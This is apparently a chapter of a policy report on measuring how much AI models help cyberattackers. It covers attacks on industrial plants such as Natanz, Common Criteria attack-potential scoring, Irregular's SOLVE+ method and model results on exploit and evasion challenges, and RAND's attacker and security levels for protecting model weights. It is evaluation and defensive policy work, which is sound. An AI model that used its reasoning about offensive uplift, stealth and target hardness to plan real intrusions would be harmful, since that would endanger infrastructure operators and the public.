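Cyberattacks with physical effects are still rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. If they are rare mainly because few people understand both hacking and industrial engineering, AI could quickly make them more common. Katell Thielemann, a Gartner analyst, told TechTarget that anyone determined enough could now learn how a plant's controls work by giving AI publicly available drawings and manuals. Security specialists quoted by Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, say that the effort of learning such specialised systems used to deter hackers.

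The separate kinds of help also reinforce each other. A model that has read a plant's documents can write a simulation of it, test thousands of attacks on the simulation and put the best one into the malware, which then needs less feedback from inside the plant. The same documents would also improve the attacker's chance of getting the malware in, by making a fake email from a supplier more convincing. GPT-5.5, an older model than Astra, succeeded in most of its runs within an hour, on controllers it had to work out for itself. Stuxnet's makers needed years and the resources of a state, but a future attacker might need only a small team and a few months.

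#### The case that it will not

The hardest parts of the Natanz attack were getting an infected file or drive into a guarded building and finding out how a unique, secret plant was built, neither of which involved much reading or writing. If the reports about Dimona are right, the attackers also had to obtain working centrifuges. Public manuals describe how a Siemens controller works, but not how Iran had arranged its valves. An AI model that lacks these facts may still give a confident-sounding answer, which the attacker cannot check without a replica.

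Making one part of a project cheaper also has a limited effect on the total cost. Suppose that writing software accounts for 40% of the cost of an attack like Stuxnet, and AI cuts that part by 90%. The total falls by 36%. Even if the software were free, the attacker would still pay 60% of the original cost. These figures are invented, and AI would reduce some of the other costs too, but a project that only a few governments could afford before would probably remain too expensive for a criminal gang.

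Attackers on an isolated network also get few chances to learn from failure. The Triton attackers lost their access to the plant after one mistake. The models tested by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, could try up to 100 actions in each run, and no one was trying to detect them.

#### Which plants this protects

The second argument is more convincing for a plant like Natanz, which has real isolation, unusual machinery and secret documents. There, AI is likely to help mainly states that already have spies and engineers, by speeding up their preparations and letting them attempt more operations. The uplift is still substantial, but it goes to few attackers.

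Few industrial sites are like Natanz. A typical factory or waterworks uses standard equipment with public manuals and has at least one connection to an office network. Much of its hardness has come from how few attackers understood such systems, and this is the protection AI weakens most. The Monterrey utility's control systems stayed out of reach because its passwords were not on Claude's list. Neither isolation nor the complexity of its pumps protected them.

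## Common Criteria and SOLVE+, two ways to score difficulty

An isolated enrichment plant is clearly harder to attack than a pump controller with a default password, but most targets lie between the two, and comparing them requires a scale. Laboratories that certify products under the Common Criteria, an international security standard, add up points for what an attacker would need to break a product. The evaluation company Irregular uses SOLVE+ to rate how difficult each step of an attack would be for a person.

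### Attack potential under the Common Criteria

An evaluator looks for weaknesses in a product, such as a smart card or an operating system, and works out how an attacker could exploit each one. The evaluator then scores each attack in points, known as its attack potential, using *CEM:2022* (2022), Common Criteria's official evaluation methodology. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), new evaluations have had to use this edition since 30 June 2024, with one exception that lasts until the end of 2026.

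| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two to six months in turn; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
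| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time is the time taken to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out. A proficient person knows how security behaves in that type of product, while an expert also understands the algorithms, hardware and attack techniques involved. Restricted knowledge is information a manufacturer shares under a confidentiality agreement, and critical knowledge is information only a few people have.

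The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access to the product, or how many copies of it the attack uses up. Access is easy if the attacker needs it for less than a day, moderate if for less than a month, and difficult if for a month or more, or if the attack uses up at least 100 copies. Bespoke equipment is very expensive, specially made, or so specialised that its distribution is controlled.

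The total places the attack in one of five bands.

| Total | Attacker needed for the attack | Strongest attacker the product resists if the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None of the rated classes |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

These labels are easy to misread because each band is named after the attacker who succeeds. In the methodology's example, a manufacturer claims the highest level of resistance, but evaluators break the product with an attack worth 21 points. The attack is in the High band, so the product resists only Moderate attackers and fails the evaluation.

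One easy attack is enough to lower a product's rating, no matter how many harder attacks the product resists. Weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may also be easier to exploit together.

The methodology describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for different technologies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a separate guide for one group of products, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). The points are therefore structured expert judgement, and the difference between 19 and 20 matters less than the bands suggest.

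### The same AI help against two targets

The next table applies these weights to two invented attacks. One is on an ordinary product, using public information and standard equipment. The other is on an isolated plant, where the attacker needs secret design details, long access and specially built equipment. The method is intended for products rather than whole plants, but the factors still make sense here. In both cases, AI lets a proficient person do in a week what used to take an expert two months.

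| | Product, without AI | Product, with AI | Plant, without AI | Plant, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **17** | **8** | **41** | **32** |
| **Band** | Moderate | Basic | Beyond High | Beyond High |

AI lowers each attack's score by nine points. The product used to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers and now resists none of the rated classes, although its code has not changed. Most of the drop comes from the time AI saves. If AI saved only time, the attack would score 11 and need an Enhanced-Basic attacker, whereas if it replaced only expertise, the attack would score 14 and stay in the Moderate band.

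The plant's second total needs checking, because an attack that takes a week from start to finish can't require a month of access. If AI shortens everything to a week, the access rating drops to moderate and the total falls to 26, barely inside the top band. If the attacker still has to wait more than a month for someone to carry a drive into the building, the wait counts as elapsed time and the total is 38.

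The plant stays in the top band either way, but only because so few people know its secrets. If whole design teams knew them, the knowledge would count as sensitive instead of critical, and the one-week attack would score 22, meaning the plant would resist attackers only up to the Moderate level.

The top band also covers a wide range of difficulty, from 25 points to the maximum of 57. An attack on the plant that falls from 41 points to 32 has become much easier, but it stays in the same band. The scale for time has a similar limit, since a seven-month project and a seven-year project both score 19.

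At the other extreme, saving a little time can make an impossible attack possible. The methodology also has a grade, "none", for attacks that need longer access than the attacker can get. Its example is an encryption key that takes two weeks to steal but that the owner changes every week. If AI shortened the theft to five days, the attack would become feasible.

#### AI as equipment

The attacker's AI model also has to be classified as equipment. A model that anyone can use would be standard equipment and add no points. One that its developer supplies only to vetted customers would add seven, because it would fit the definition of bespoke equipment, whose distribution is controlled. The AI-assisted attack on the ordinary product would then score 15 instead of 8 and stay in the Moderate band. Restricting access to a model can thus keep a product hard to attack for everyone who can't get the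 model, until an equally capable one is freely available.

#### Delays that AI cannot shorten

Some delays do not depend on the attacker's skill. The methodology gives the example of a terminal that accepts a secret number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no simple sequences. These rules leave 5,026 possible four-digit numbers. Because the terminal locks after repeated mistakes, an attacker can try only 60 an hour and needs about 42 hours on average.

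If the example used a six-digit number, there would be about 151,000 possibilities and finding the right one would take 52 days on average, which raises the points for time from one to seven. An AI model might predict which numbers people prefer, but it can't make the terminal accept guesses faster. Limits like this should keep their value better than protections that depend on attackers being unskilled.

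### From SOLVE to SOLVE+

Attack potential has only four grades of expertise and does not distinguish an attacker who writes excellent exploits from one who is good at avoiding detection. Irregular needed more detail to test AI models. *Introducing SOLVE* describes Irregular's original system, which rates challenges that require finding and exploiting a software flaw.

One way to measure the difficulty of such a challenge is to let people attempt it. This is expensive, and results from different competitions are hard to compare because the competitors differ. Under SOLVE, an evaluator who knows the solution instead gives separate scores from 0 to 10 for understanding the code, finding the flaw, writing the exploit and any specialist knowledge required. A formula combines these into a total close to the highest of the four.

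Irregular checked SOLVE scores against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian hacking competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It measured agreement with R², which ranges from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction). SOLVE scores had an R² of 0.83 with the number of teams that solved a challenge and 0.72 with the time until the first team solved it, both on logarithmic scales. Those two measures had an R² of only 0.88 with each other, so 0.83 is close to the best that any score could do.

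This is good evidence that SOLVE measures difficulty for people, although 16 challenges is a small sample, Irregular chose them itself, and a few were clear outliers.

A real attacker needs more than exploits. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the method to whole operations by scoring six capabilities:

- vulnerability research, or finding flaws in code;
- exploit development;
- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance;
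- operational security, or avoiding detection and adapting to defences;
- social engineering, or deceiving people;
- planning, orchestration and operational diversity, or holding a long operation together and using many different tools in it.

Evaluators divide an operation into steps and score the first five capabilities separately for each step, using tables that describe each score. In the table for the size of a reconnaissance task, a 10 is a "Hardened target with active counter-reconnaissance measures", where almost nothing is visible at the start. This table describes what "hardened" means, which OpenAI's thresholds do not, but it covers only the reconnaissance part of an attack.

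The scores for a step combine as follows, where c is the score for each capability and n is the number of capabilities:

step score = ln(sum of eᶜ − (n − 1))

The natural logarithm, ln, undoes the exponential, so the result is on the same scale as the input scores. Each extra point means roughly 2.7 times as much difficulty, so the hardest capability contributes the most. Subtracting n − 1 stops capabilities that score zero from adding anything, since e⁰ is 1. In Irregular's examples, a 3.0 for exploit development and a 1.9 for operational security give a step score of 3.2, while two scores of 3.0 give 3.7.

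The same formula then combines the steps. Orchestration enters only at the end, because it belongs to the operation as a whole:

SOLVE+ = orchestration / 5 + ln(sum of eˢ − (n − 1))

Here s is each step's score and n is the number of steps. Dividing by five means orchestration can add at most two points, which Irregular calls its best current estimate.

A total score below 4 is Easy, within reach of a newcomer to security research. A score of 4 to 6.9 is Medium and takes an experienced researcher. A score of 7 to 8.9 is Hard and takes an expert, and a score of 9 or above takes the very best researchers.

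### The APT29 example

Irregular demonstrates the method on a ten-step scenario that imitates APT29, an espionage group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The research organisation MITRE built the scenario from public reports of the group's methods. The attacker tricks someone into opening a malicious document, quickly copies whatever is within reach, and decides whether the victim is worth more effort. If so, the attacker switches to stealthier software, steals login details and uses them to enter a second computer.

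The hardest step, moving to the second computer, scores 3.4. Collecting data on the first computer and sending it out scores 3.0. Orchestration scores 4.2, and the whole scenario scores 5.4.

| Stage of the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Hardest step alone | 3.4 |
| Two hardest steps: ln(e³·⁴ + e³·⁰ − 1) | 3.9 |
| All ten steps together | About 4.6 |
| Orchestration: 4.2 / 5 | 0.84 |
| Total | 5.4 |

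The figure for all ten steps is derived from the total. It implies that the other eight average a little under 2.

A newcomer could therefore complete any one of the steps, but completing all ten takes an experienced researcher. A test that gave a model the steps one at a time would miss much of what makes the operation difficult. For the same reason, the total score can hide important differences. The first, shorter version of Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* warned that a single score may be misleading and recommended looking at each capability.

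### How stealth enters the score

Stealth counts as part of operational security, so it raises the score of any step where the attacker has to avoid detection. In the APT29 scenario, it makes almost no difference to the two hardest steps, where the difficulty is technical. Gathering data on the second computer is technically simple and scores only 0.8, most of which comes from the need to stay hidden.

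This lets evaluators record how well a target's owners watch it. Suppose the same ten steps were on a better-monitored network, where each also needed a certain level of operational security. Adding that level to each step gives approximately these totals.

| Operational security needed at every step | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|
| As in Irregular's example | 5.4 | Medium |
| 3 | 6.5 | Medium |
| 5 | 8.2 | Hard |

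The two lower rows are illustrative, not Irregular's scores. They show that monitoring can raise the skill an operation requires from that of an experienced researcher to that of an expert, even if the software and passwords stay the same.

The separate scores matter for AI because models improve more at some skills than others. On Irregular's short tests, GPT-6 Astra's success rate in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success rate in evasion hardly changed. This suggests that the well-monitored version of the network lost less of its hardness than the original.

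However, SOLVE+ does not measure the chance of getting caught. A step that scores 5 for stealth needs a skilled attacker, but the score doesn't show whether one mistake would end the whole operation or only delay it by an hour. Readers would also need to know the penalty for setting off an alert, and AISI's simulated networks have no such penalty.

Irregular also leaves physical tasks out of SOLVE+, on the grounds that AI systems can't currently do them. SOLVE+ can rate how hard it is to deceive an engineer who might carry a USB stick into an isolated plant, but not how hard it is to get into the building or obtain centrifuges to practise on. Attack potential, the Common Criteria measure, covers both through its access and equipment factors. SOLVE+ alone would therefore underrate the difficulty of attacking a plant like Natanz.

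### Predicting difficulty before anyone knows the flaw

An evaluator must know the solution to a challenge to give it a SOLVE score. SOLVE therefore can't score challenges in which the model must find a zero-day, since nobody knows beforehand what the flaw is or whether there is one. Irregular's tests on real products, described in *FrontierCyber*, contain many such challenges, so the company predicts their difficulty instead.

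Before a model attempts a challenge, evaluators score it on properties that usually make software hard to attack. These include the programming language, how readable and complex the code is, how closely other researchers have examined it and how often they have found flaws. Evaluators also consider where the attacker starts, which protections are in place and how many flaws the attacker will probably have to combine. For a phone, they start with the score for similar software, such as its browser, and multiply it to account for the route of attack, the objective and the device's settings. The final score puts each challenge in an Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite band.

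After the run, Irregular compares the prediction with what the model did. It gives separate credit for partial progress, which it detects with hidden markers. On one phone, for example, it installed an app with a distinctive name that the browser could not legitimately access. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches its goal.

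Irregular reports these success rates for the same set of 226 challenges.

| Predicted band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, although success should fall steadily from Easy to Hard if the bands work as intended. Astra did clearly better on Easy challenges than on the other two bands. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones, so below the Elite band the predictions were almost no guide to what it could solve.

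Chance could explain part of this. Irregular does not give the number of challenges in each band, but if seven are Elite, as OpenAI reports, the totals would fit about 39 Easy, 90 Medium and 90 Hard challenges, among other splits. With bands of about that size, scores on two equally difficult bands would differ by at least Astra's nine points about one time in five. GPT-5.6 Sol's results add little evidence because it attempted the same challenges, so a few placed in the wrong band would affect both models' scores. The suite also sets different objectives on the same systems, so a model that finds one new flaw might use it to solve several challenges.

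Even so, if Hard challenges had been much harder for these models than Medium ones, the results would probably have shown it. There are two plausible reasons why they did not. The predictions may have been wrong, because well-examined software sometimes contains a simple flaw that everyone has missed. Irregular accepts that any single prediction can be inaccurate, and recommends judging a model across the whole suite. Or the predictions may have been accurate only for people, because code that is long or unpleasant to read slows down a human researcher, but perhaps not a model that handles compiled programs as well as Astra does.

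The success rates don't show which explanation is right, but Irregular could check by giving the solved challenges ordinary SOLVE scores, since their flaws are now known. If most of the solved Hard challenges contain simple flaws, the predictions were wrong. If the flaws are as difficult as predicted, human difficulty was a poor guide to what is difficult for these models. The check would tend to favour the first explanation, because it would cover only solved challenges, which are likely to be the easier ones in each band.

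Until then, developers should be careful about using these bands in a threshold. A rule that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve Hard challenges assumes that it will master Medium ones first, and Astra has not. The failure on all Elite challenges fits Irregular's finding about "fully hardened" targets, but it is weak support for the top of the scale because OpenAI counts only seven such challenges. Comparing scores from different editions of the suite is also not a way to track progress, because the software in the suite changes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the older model had solved 19 of 197 challenges, a lower rate than its later 34 of 226.

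### Difficulty for people and for machines

Irregular deliberately designed SOLVE+ to measure difficulty for humans. People have worked on security problems long enough for "newcomer" and "expert" to have established meanings, whereas Irregular calls difficulty for models "a less established concept".

Human difficulty also makes it possible to estimate uplift. If a model completes a step that normally takes an expert, the uplift is large for a novice and small for an expert. On this reading, a novice trying to copy the APT29 operation would gain little from help with any single step and much more from help combining the ten steps.

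Human difficulty is a worse measure of how well a target would resist an attacker who has AI. A scale based on human difficulty would have given high scores to the harder tasks in the RAND trial, yet AI agents later solved them all. A target can also be harder for models than for people, since models seem to fall for decoys more often. Irregular acknowledges that difficulty for people and for models may diverge significantly in future.

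Attack potential deals with this problem better because it does not depend on who or what does the work. One factor can substitute for another, and the evaluator counts the successful combination with the fewest points. If a new AI model makes an attack quicker, the points fall. Common Criteria also instructs evaluators of products made of certified components to re-examine old weaknesses if new technology has made them much easier to exploit. But certificates aren't updated automatically, so if a product was certified before such a model appeared, its rating may now be too high.

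A SOLVE+ score should change much less than an attack potential rating as new models appear, because the demands a step makes on an unaided person do not depend on which models are available. SOLVE+ is therefore more useful for comparing models, while attack potential is more useful for describing how much protection a target still has. But a SOLVE+ score stays fixed only if the person is assumed to work without AI. A security researcher in 2026 may well use a model every day, and a newcomer using a model might now manage a step that once took an expert. Evaluators would have to state whether they assume the person uses AI.

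Measuring difficulty directly for machines would avoid that ambiguity. Testers could report how often a named model reaches an objective and how much each success costs, which is possible with AISI's results for its simulated networks. But such figures apply only to one model with one set of tools, and the next release can make them obsolete.

A developer could reasonably report both the human score, to show which attackers would gain a new ability, and the machine's cost, to show how much resistance the target has left. Neither number determines when a model needs stronger safeguards. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) leaves the link between measured capabilities and risk thresholds for future work.

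## RAND's paired levels for attackers and defences

A difficulty score does not identify the attackers and defences a threshold should name, but the research organisation RAND has a scale for each. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level should stop attackers at the same-numbered level of operational capacity. RAND designed the scales to help AI companies protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

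### The five attacker levels

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own infrastructure, no access |
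| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has less skill and money but good access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, including specialists in spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as intercepted communications |
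| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The levels describe operations, so one group can appear at several levels. A capable gang counts as OC2 when it attacks without a particular target. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Each budget covers a single operation and excludes what the attacker already owns, which for a state may include a stock of zero-days.

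RAND acknowledges that it has simplified funding, skill, staff, access and infrastructure into one scale, in which each level includes the capacities of the levels below it. OC3 fits this scale least well because it includes both a gang of ten outsiders and a single researcher with a grudge, who have little in common. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same.

### How RAND built the security levels

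RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 routes to a company's model weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. For each route, it estimated how likely an operation at each level was to succeed against an average technology company with basic (SL1) security. It scored these chances from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (above 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points.

By these estimates, an OC1 operation has no better than a 60% chance of success on any of the 38 routes. The chance exceeds 60% on two routes for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. The step from a lone professional (OC2) to a criminal syndicate or an insider (OC3) therefore raises the count by 11, compared with two for the step from amateur (OC1) to professional.

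RAND places defences against an attack route in the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for that route. Finding and exploiting a zero-day scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so defences against it start at SL2. The score first rises above 1 at OC3 for bribery and at OC4 for getting a spy hired. RAND adjusted the results after further discussion with the experts.

| Level | Examples of measures |
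|---|---|
| SL1 | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic incident response |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers; hardware security keys for sensitive actions; outside security reviews; qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them; approval by several people for sensitive actions; a programme against insider threats; decoys; two independent layers of security |
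| SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; hardware and software only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source; eight independent layers |

Each security level includes all the measures from the levels below it. SL1 to SL4 describe systems that "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, or most of them, but RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable.

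The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A threshold that refers to SL2 therefore has much firmer support than one that refers to SL4 or SL5.

### How companies and researchers use the scale

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promises security "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for each kind of misuse it covers. The review points out that RAND defines the attacker in numbers but leaves the word "likely" vague. "Likely" could describe a system that stops 95% of attempts or one that stops 60%. If the attempts are independent, the first system has a 36% chance of stopping 20 in a row, while the second has a chance of about one in 27,000.

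Other work concentrates on SL5. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft requires an air-gapped network, with the weights in separate enclaves inside it. A physical limit on how much data can leave each enclave should prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes special SL5 buildings for running models, with devices that let data travel in only one direction.

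All of these uses concern how well an AI company should protect itself. A cyber capability threshold would instead apply the security levels to the people and organisations that someone might attack with the company's model.

### IEC 62443

RAND mentions IEC 62443, an existing standard for industrial control systems that has similar levels. Its levels have the same short names as RAND's but different meanings. The table combines the descriptions in PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* and OT Security Notes (2026). The last column is only a rough comparison.

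| IEC level | What it protects against | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Accidental or casual violations | None |
| SL2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | SL1 or SL2 |
| SL3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial control | SL3 |
| SL4 | Sophisticated means and high resources, typically those of a state | SL4 or SL5 |

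The IEC and RAND levels do not match exactly, even in the middle. OT Security Notes puts disgruntled employees at IEC's SL2, while RAND puts them at OC3. IEC's SL3 also assumes that the attacker understands industrial systems. RAND's levels do not specify this knowledge, although it made a great difference in the attacks on water controllers and at Natanz.

The standard also separates three kinds of level that people easily confuse. According to SEQRED's *IEC 62443*, a manufacturer declares a product's capability level, while an assessor has to verify the achieved level in the running system. The owner chooses a target level for each zone of a plant, because one level for the whole plant would be too crude.

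For example, some of the Hitachi units damaged in Poland could reject fake firmware, but their sites lacked that protection because the check was off.

Each zone's level is a list of seven numbers, which cover, in order, login, control of what users may do, system integrity, confidentiality, restrictions on data flow, response to events, and availability. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the example (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3). This zone has strong protection against tampering and interruption but little against the theft of data. It would be a much softer target for an attacker who only wants to copy files than for one who wants to change how the plant runs.

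A separate part of the standard combines the technical level with the maturity of the organisation's processes, because a well-designed system can still be badly run.

### A grid of attackers and defences

Neither RAND's scale nor the IEC standard sets a threshold for AI models. The grid below is derived from RAND's definitions, on the assumption that the weakest attacker likely to beat a security level is one level above the attacker that level is meant to stop. "Open" means the defences aren't designed to stop that attacker even without AI. A number shows how many levels the attacker would have to move up to get through.

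| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Off the scale |
| **OC2** | Open | 1 | 2 | 3 | Off the scale |
| **OC3** | Open | Open | 1 | 2 | Off the scale |
| **OC4** | Open | Open | Open | 1 | Off the scale |
| **OC5** | Open | Open | Open | Open | Off the scale |

A threshold could specify one cell, such as "The model lets an OC2 attacker succeed against SL3 targets." Without AI, that would normally take an OC4 operation, with 100 people, a year and $10 million. The model would have to let one person do it in several weeks with $10,000.

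A version that testers could use needs more detail:

- with the model, one capable security professional who has several weeks, $10,000 and no prior access reaches a stated objective in more than 20% of attempts;
- the target has all the measures on RAND's SL3 list, and they are working during the test;
- without the model, the same person succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts.

The 20% comes from RAND's cutoff for a feasible attack, although RAND applies it to single routes rather than whole operations. The 5% is arbitrary. If the true success rate were 20%, 14 attempts would all fail only about 4% of the time, so 14 failures would be fairly good evidence that the model was below the threshold.

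The attacker's budget also determines how much AI use a tester should allow. AISI put the cost of a full attempt at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 at $85, so an OC2 attacker could afford about 117 attempts. A tester who gave the model only one attempt would underestimate this attacker, at least on a network where failed attempts have no consequences.

A developer would not have to test every cell. Because both scales are cumulative, a model that lets OC2 attackers beat SL3 should also help them beat SL2 and help OC3 attackers beat SL3. This starting assumption is reasonable but needs some checking, since Astra did better on Irregular's Hard challenges than on its Medium ones.

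The grid has no column for the softest targets. RAND's lowest level, SL1, requires multi-factor login, so the victims of the FortiGate campaign and most of the businesses in the British survey would fall below it. PERA's version of the IEC levels includes an SL0 for systems with no particular protection. A grid for thresholds would also need an SL0, or it would leave out the targets that the least skilled attackers choose most often.

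### Two axes, or one measured twice?

RAND defines an SL3 system as one that can likely stop OC3 attackers. If hardness means only which attackers a system can likely stop, the two axes measure the same thing, and anyone can fill in the grid without testing any systems.

The circularity also makes the example threshold almost impossible to cross. Suppose OC2 attackers with AI repeatedly break into a system that everyone considered SL3. An OC3 attacker can do anything an OC2 attacker can, including use the same model, so the system evidently can't stop OC3 attackers either and, by definition, was never SL3. A developer could dismiss every successful attack this way.

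The best answer is to define the target by RAND's list of measures instead. An inspector can check whether sensitive actions need several people's approval, or whether the network contains decoys, without knowing who will attack. Testers then have to find out whether an attacker can get past those measures, and the result may differ from what RAND's experts expected. Skill and hardness also shared a scale in the formula from the first section, but they were separate quantities because either could change while the other stayed the same.

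Some dependence remains, because the lists reflect what experts in 2024 believed each kind of attacker could do. ISASecure notes that the means, resources, skills and motivation of attackers on industrial systems have all grown over two decades. The SL3 measures may therefore already fail to stop some OC3 attackers. As with the Essential Eight, the threshold should state which edition of the list it uses. It is meant to detect when a new model helps weaker attackers get past that fixed list.

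### More skill without more access

AI might give a lone professional the software skills of a state team but no spies or insiders. RAND's estimates show how limited the effect could be. The percentages are chances of success against a company with basic security. In the last row, the company also has an air-gapped network.

| Route | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a zero-day | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
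| Gaining further access after breaking in | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribery | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Physical access to devices kept elsewhere | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Getting a spy hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% |
| Digital access to an air-gapped network | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% |

Better software skills would mainly affect the first two rows. AI could also help with deception, though OC2 attackers are already good at it. AI would help much less with bribery or physical access, so it would not turn an OC2 attacker into an OC4 attacker.

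A profile with several scores would describe such an attacker better, for example OC4 for software and OC2 for access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares RAND's five levels with schemes that take a similar approach, including one that records twelve types of attacker separately from seven grades of sophistication.

The threshold does not need the profile, provided that "OC2" describes what the attacker has before using AI. Testers give the attacker the model and record whether the attack succeeds. If the target can be reached only with an insider's help, the attack fails and the model hasn't crossed the threshold. If software skill is enough, the model has crossed it, even though the attacker still has no spies. RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so a single software route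 may well be enough.

Help that improves only software skill should therefore matter most in the SL2 and SL3 columns. It should matter least at SL5, where the network is isolated and nobody works unsupervised, for much the same reasons as at Natanz. Testers should state which attack routes they left out. Success in a software-only test is good evidence that the threshold has been crossed, but failure does not rule out success by email or telephone.

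### Hospitals and dams

RAND's measures suit model weights, which are an unusual asset. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so a thief needs time to copy them and the owner has a good chance of noticing. Few people need to handle them directly. Hospital records are much smaller, and many staff need them at all hours. WannaCry harmed hospitals by locking them out of their devices, which a limit on outgoing data would not have prevented. One SL5 measure puts security ahead of keeping the system available, even during a serious fault, and doing so in a hospital could endanger patients.

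The integrity of a dam's commands matters much more than confidentiality, because the dam may have nothing worth stealing but someone could open its gates.

Different assets within the same AI company need different lists of attack routes. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the scale to the techniques and know-how used to build models. They kept the five attacker levels but added six routes, including looking over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of employees in conversation. They suggest a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2.

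The practical solution is to keep RAND's attacker levels and use different defence levels for each sector. Ten professionals with $1 million would be at the same attacker level whether they attack a laboratory or a dam, though a threshold for the dam should also specify what they know about its machinery. IEC 62443 could supply the dam's defence levels, with high scores for integrity and availability. A hospital would need its own set of requirements, perhaps the Essential Eight for its office computers and separate requirements for medical equipment. A threshold might then read "lets an OC2 attacker stop the pumps at an IEC SL3 waterworks".

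The drawback is that an SL3 waterworks and an SL3 laboratory might not be equally hard to attack, so developers could not combine results from different sectors into one score until someone had tested how the levels compare.

### Who would certify a target's level?

RAND calls its security levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it offers no certificates. The SL5 draft lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit its buildings. Either would know the site well but works for the company that wants the approval. The Australian results show that self-assessment can overstate security even when nobody intends to deceive.

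Products, control systems, developers' processes and service providers can get outside certification to the IEC standard through a body called IECEE. Certification mostly shows what these are capable of. A certificate for a pump controller doesn't show whether a utility has kept the default password. Finding the achieved level requires inspecting the controller where it is running.

Inspecting every hospital and dam that way would take far too many assessors, but a threshold requires only a few certified test targets. An independent laboratory could build a network for each level from a published list of security measures. Before each test, it would check that every measure worked and that any defenders the level required were on duty. Surveys and ordinary assessments could be used to estimate how many real organisations have similar defences.

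The developer should not choose or certify these networks, since a harder target makes its model look safer. A public body such as AISI, which already runs simulated networks, would be a better choice. It would have to recertify the networks often, because one that meets the SL3 list in January may be missing an important patch by March.

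## The October 2026 PHP flaws and defenders who also use AI

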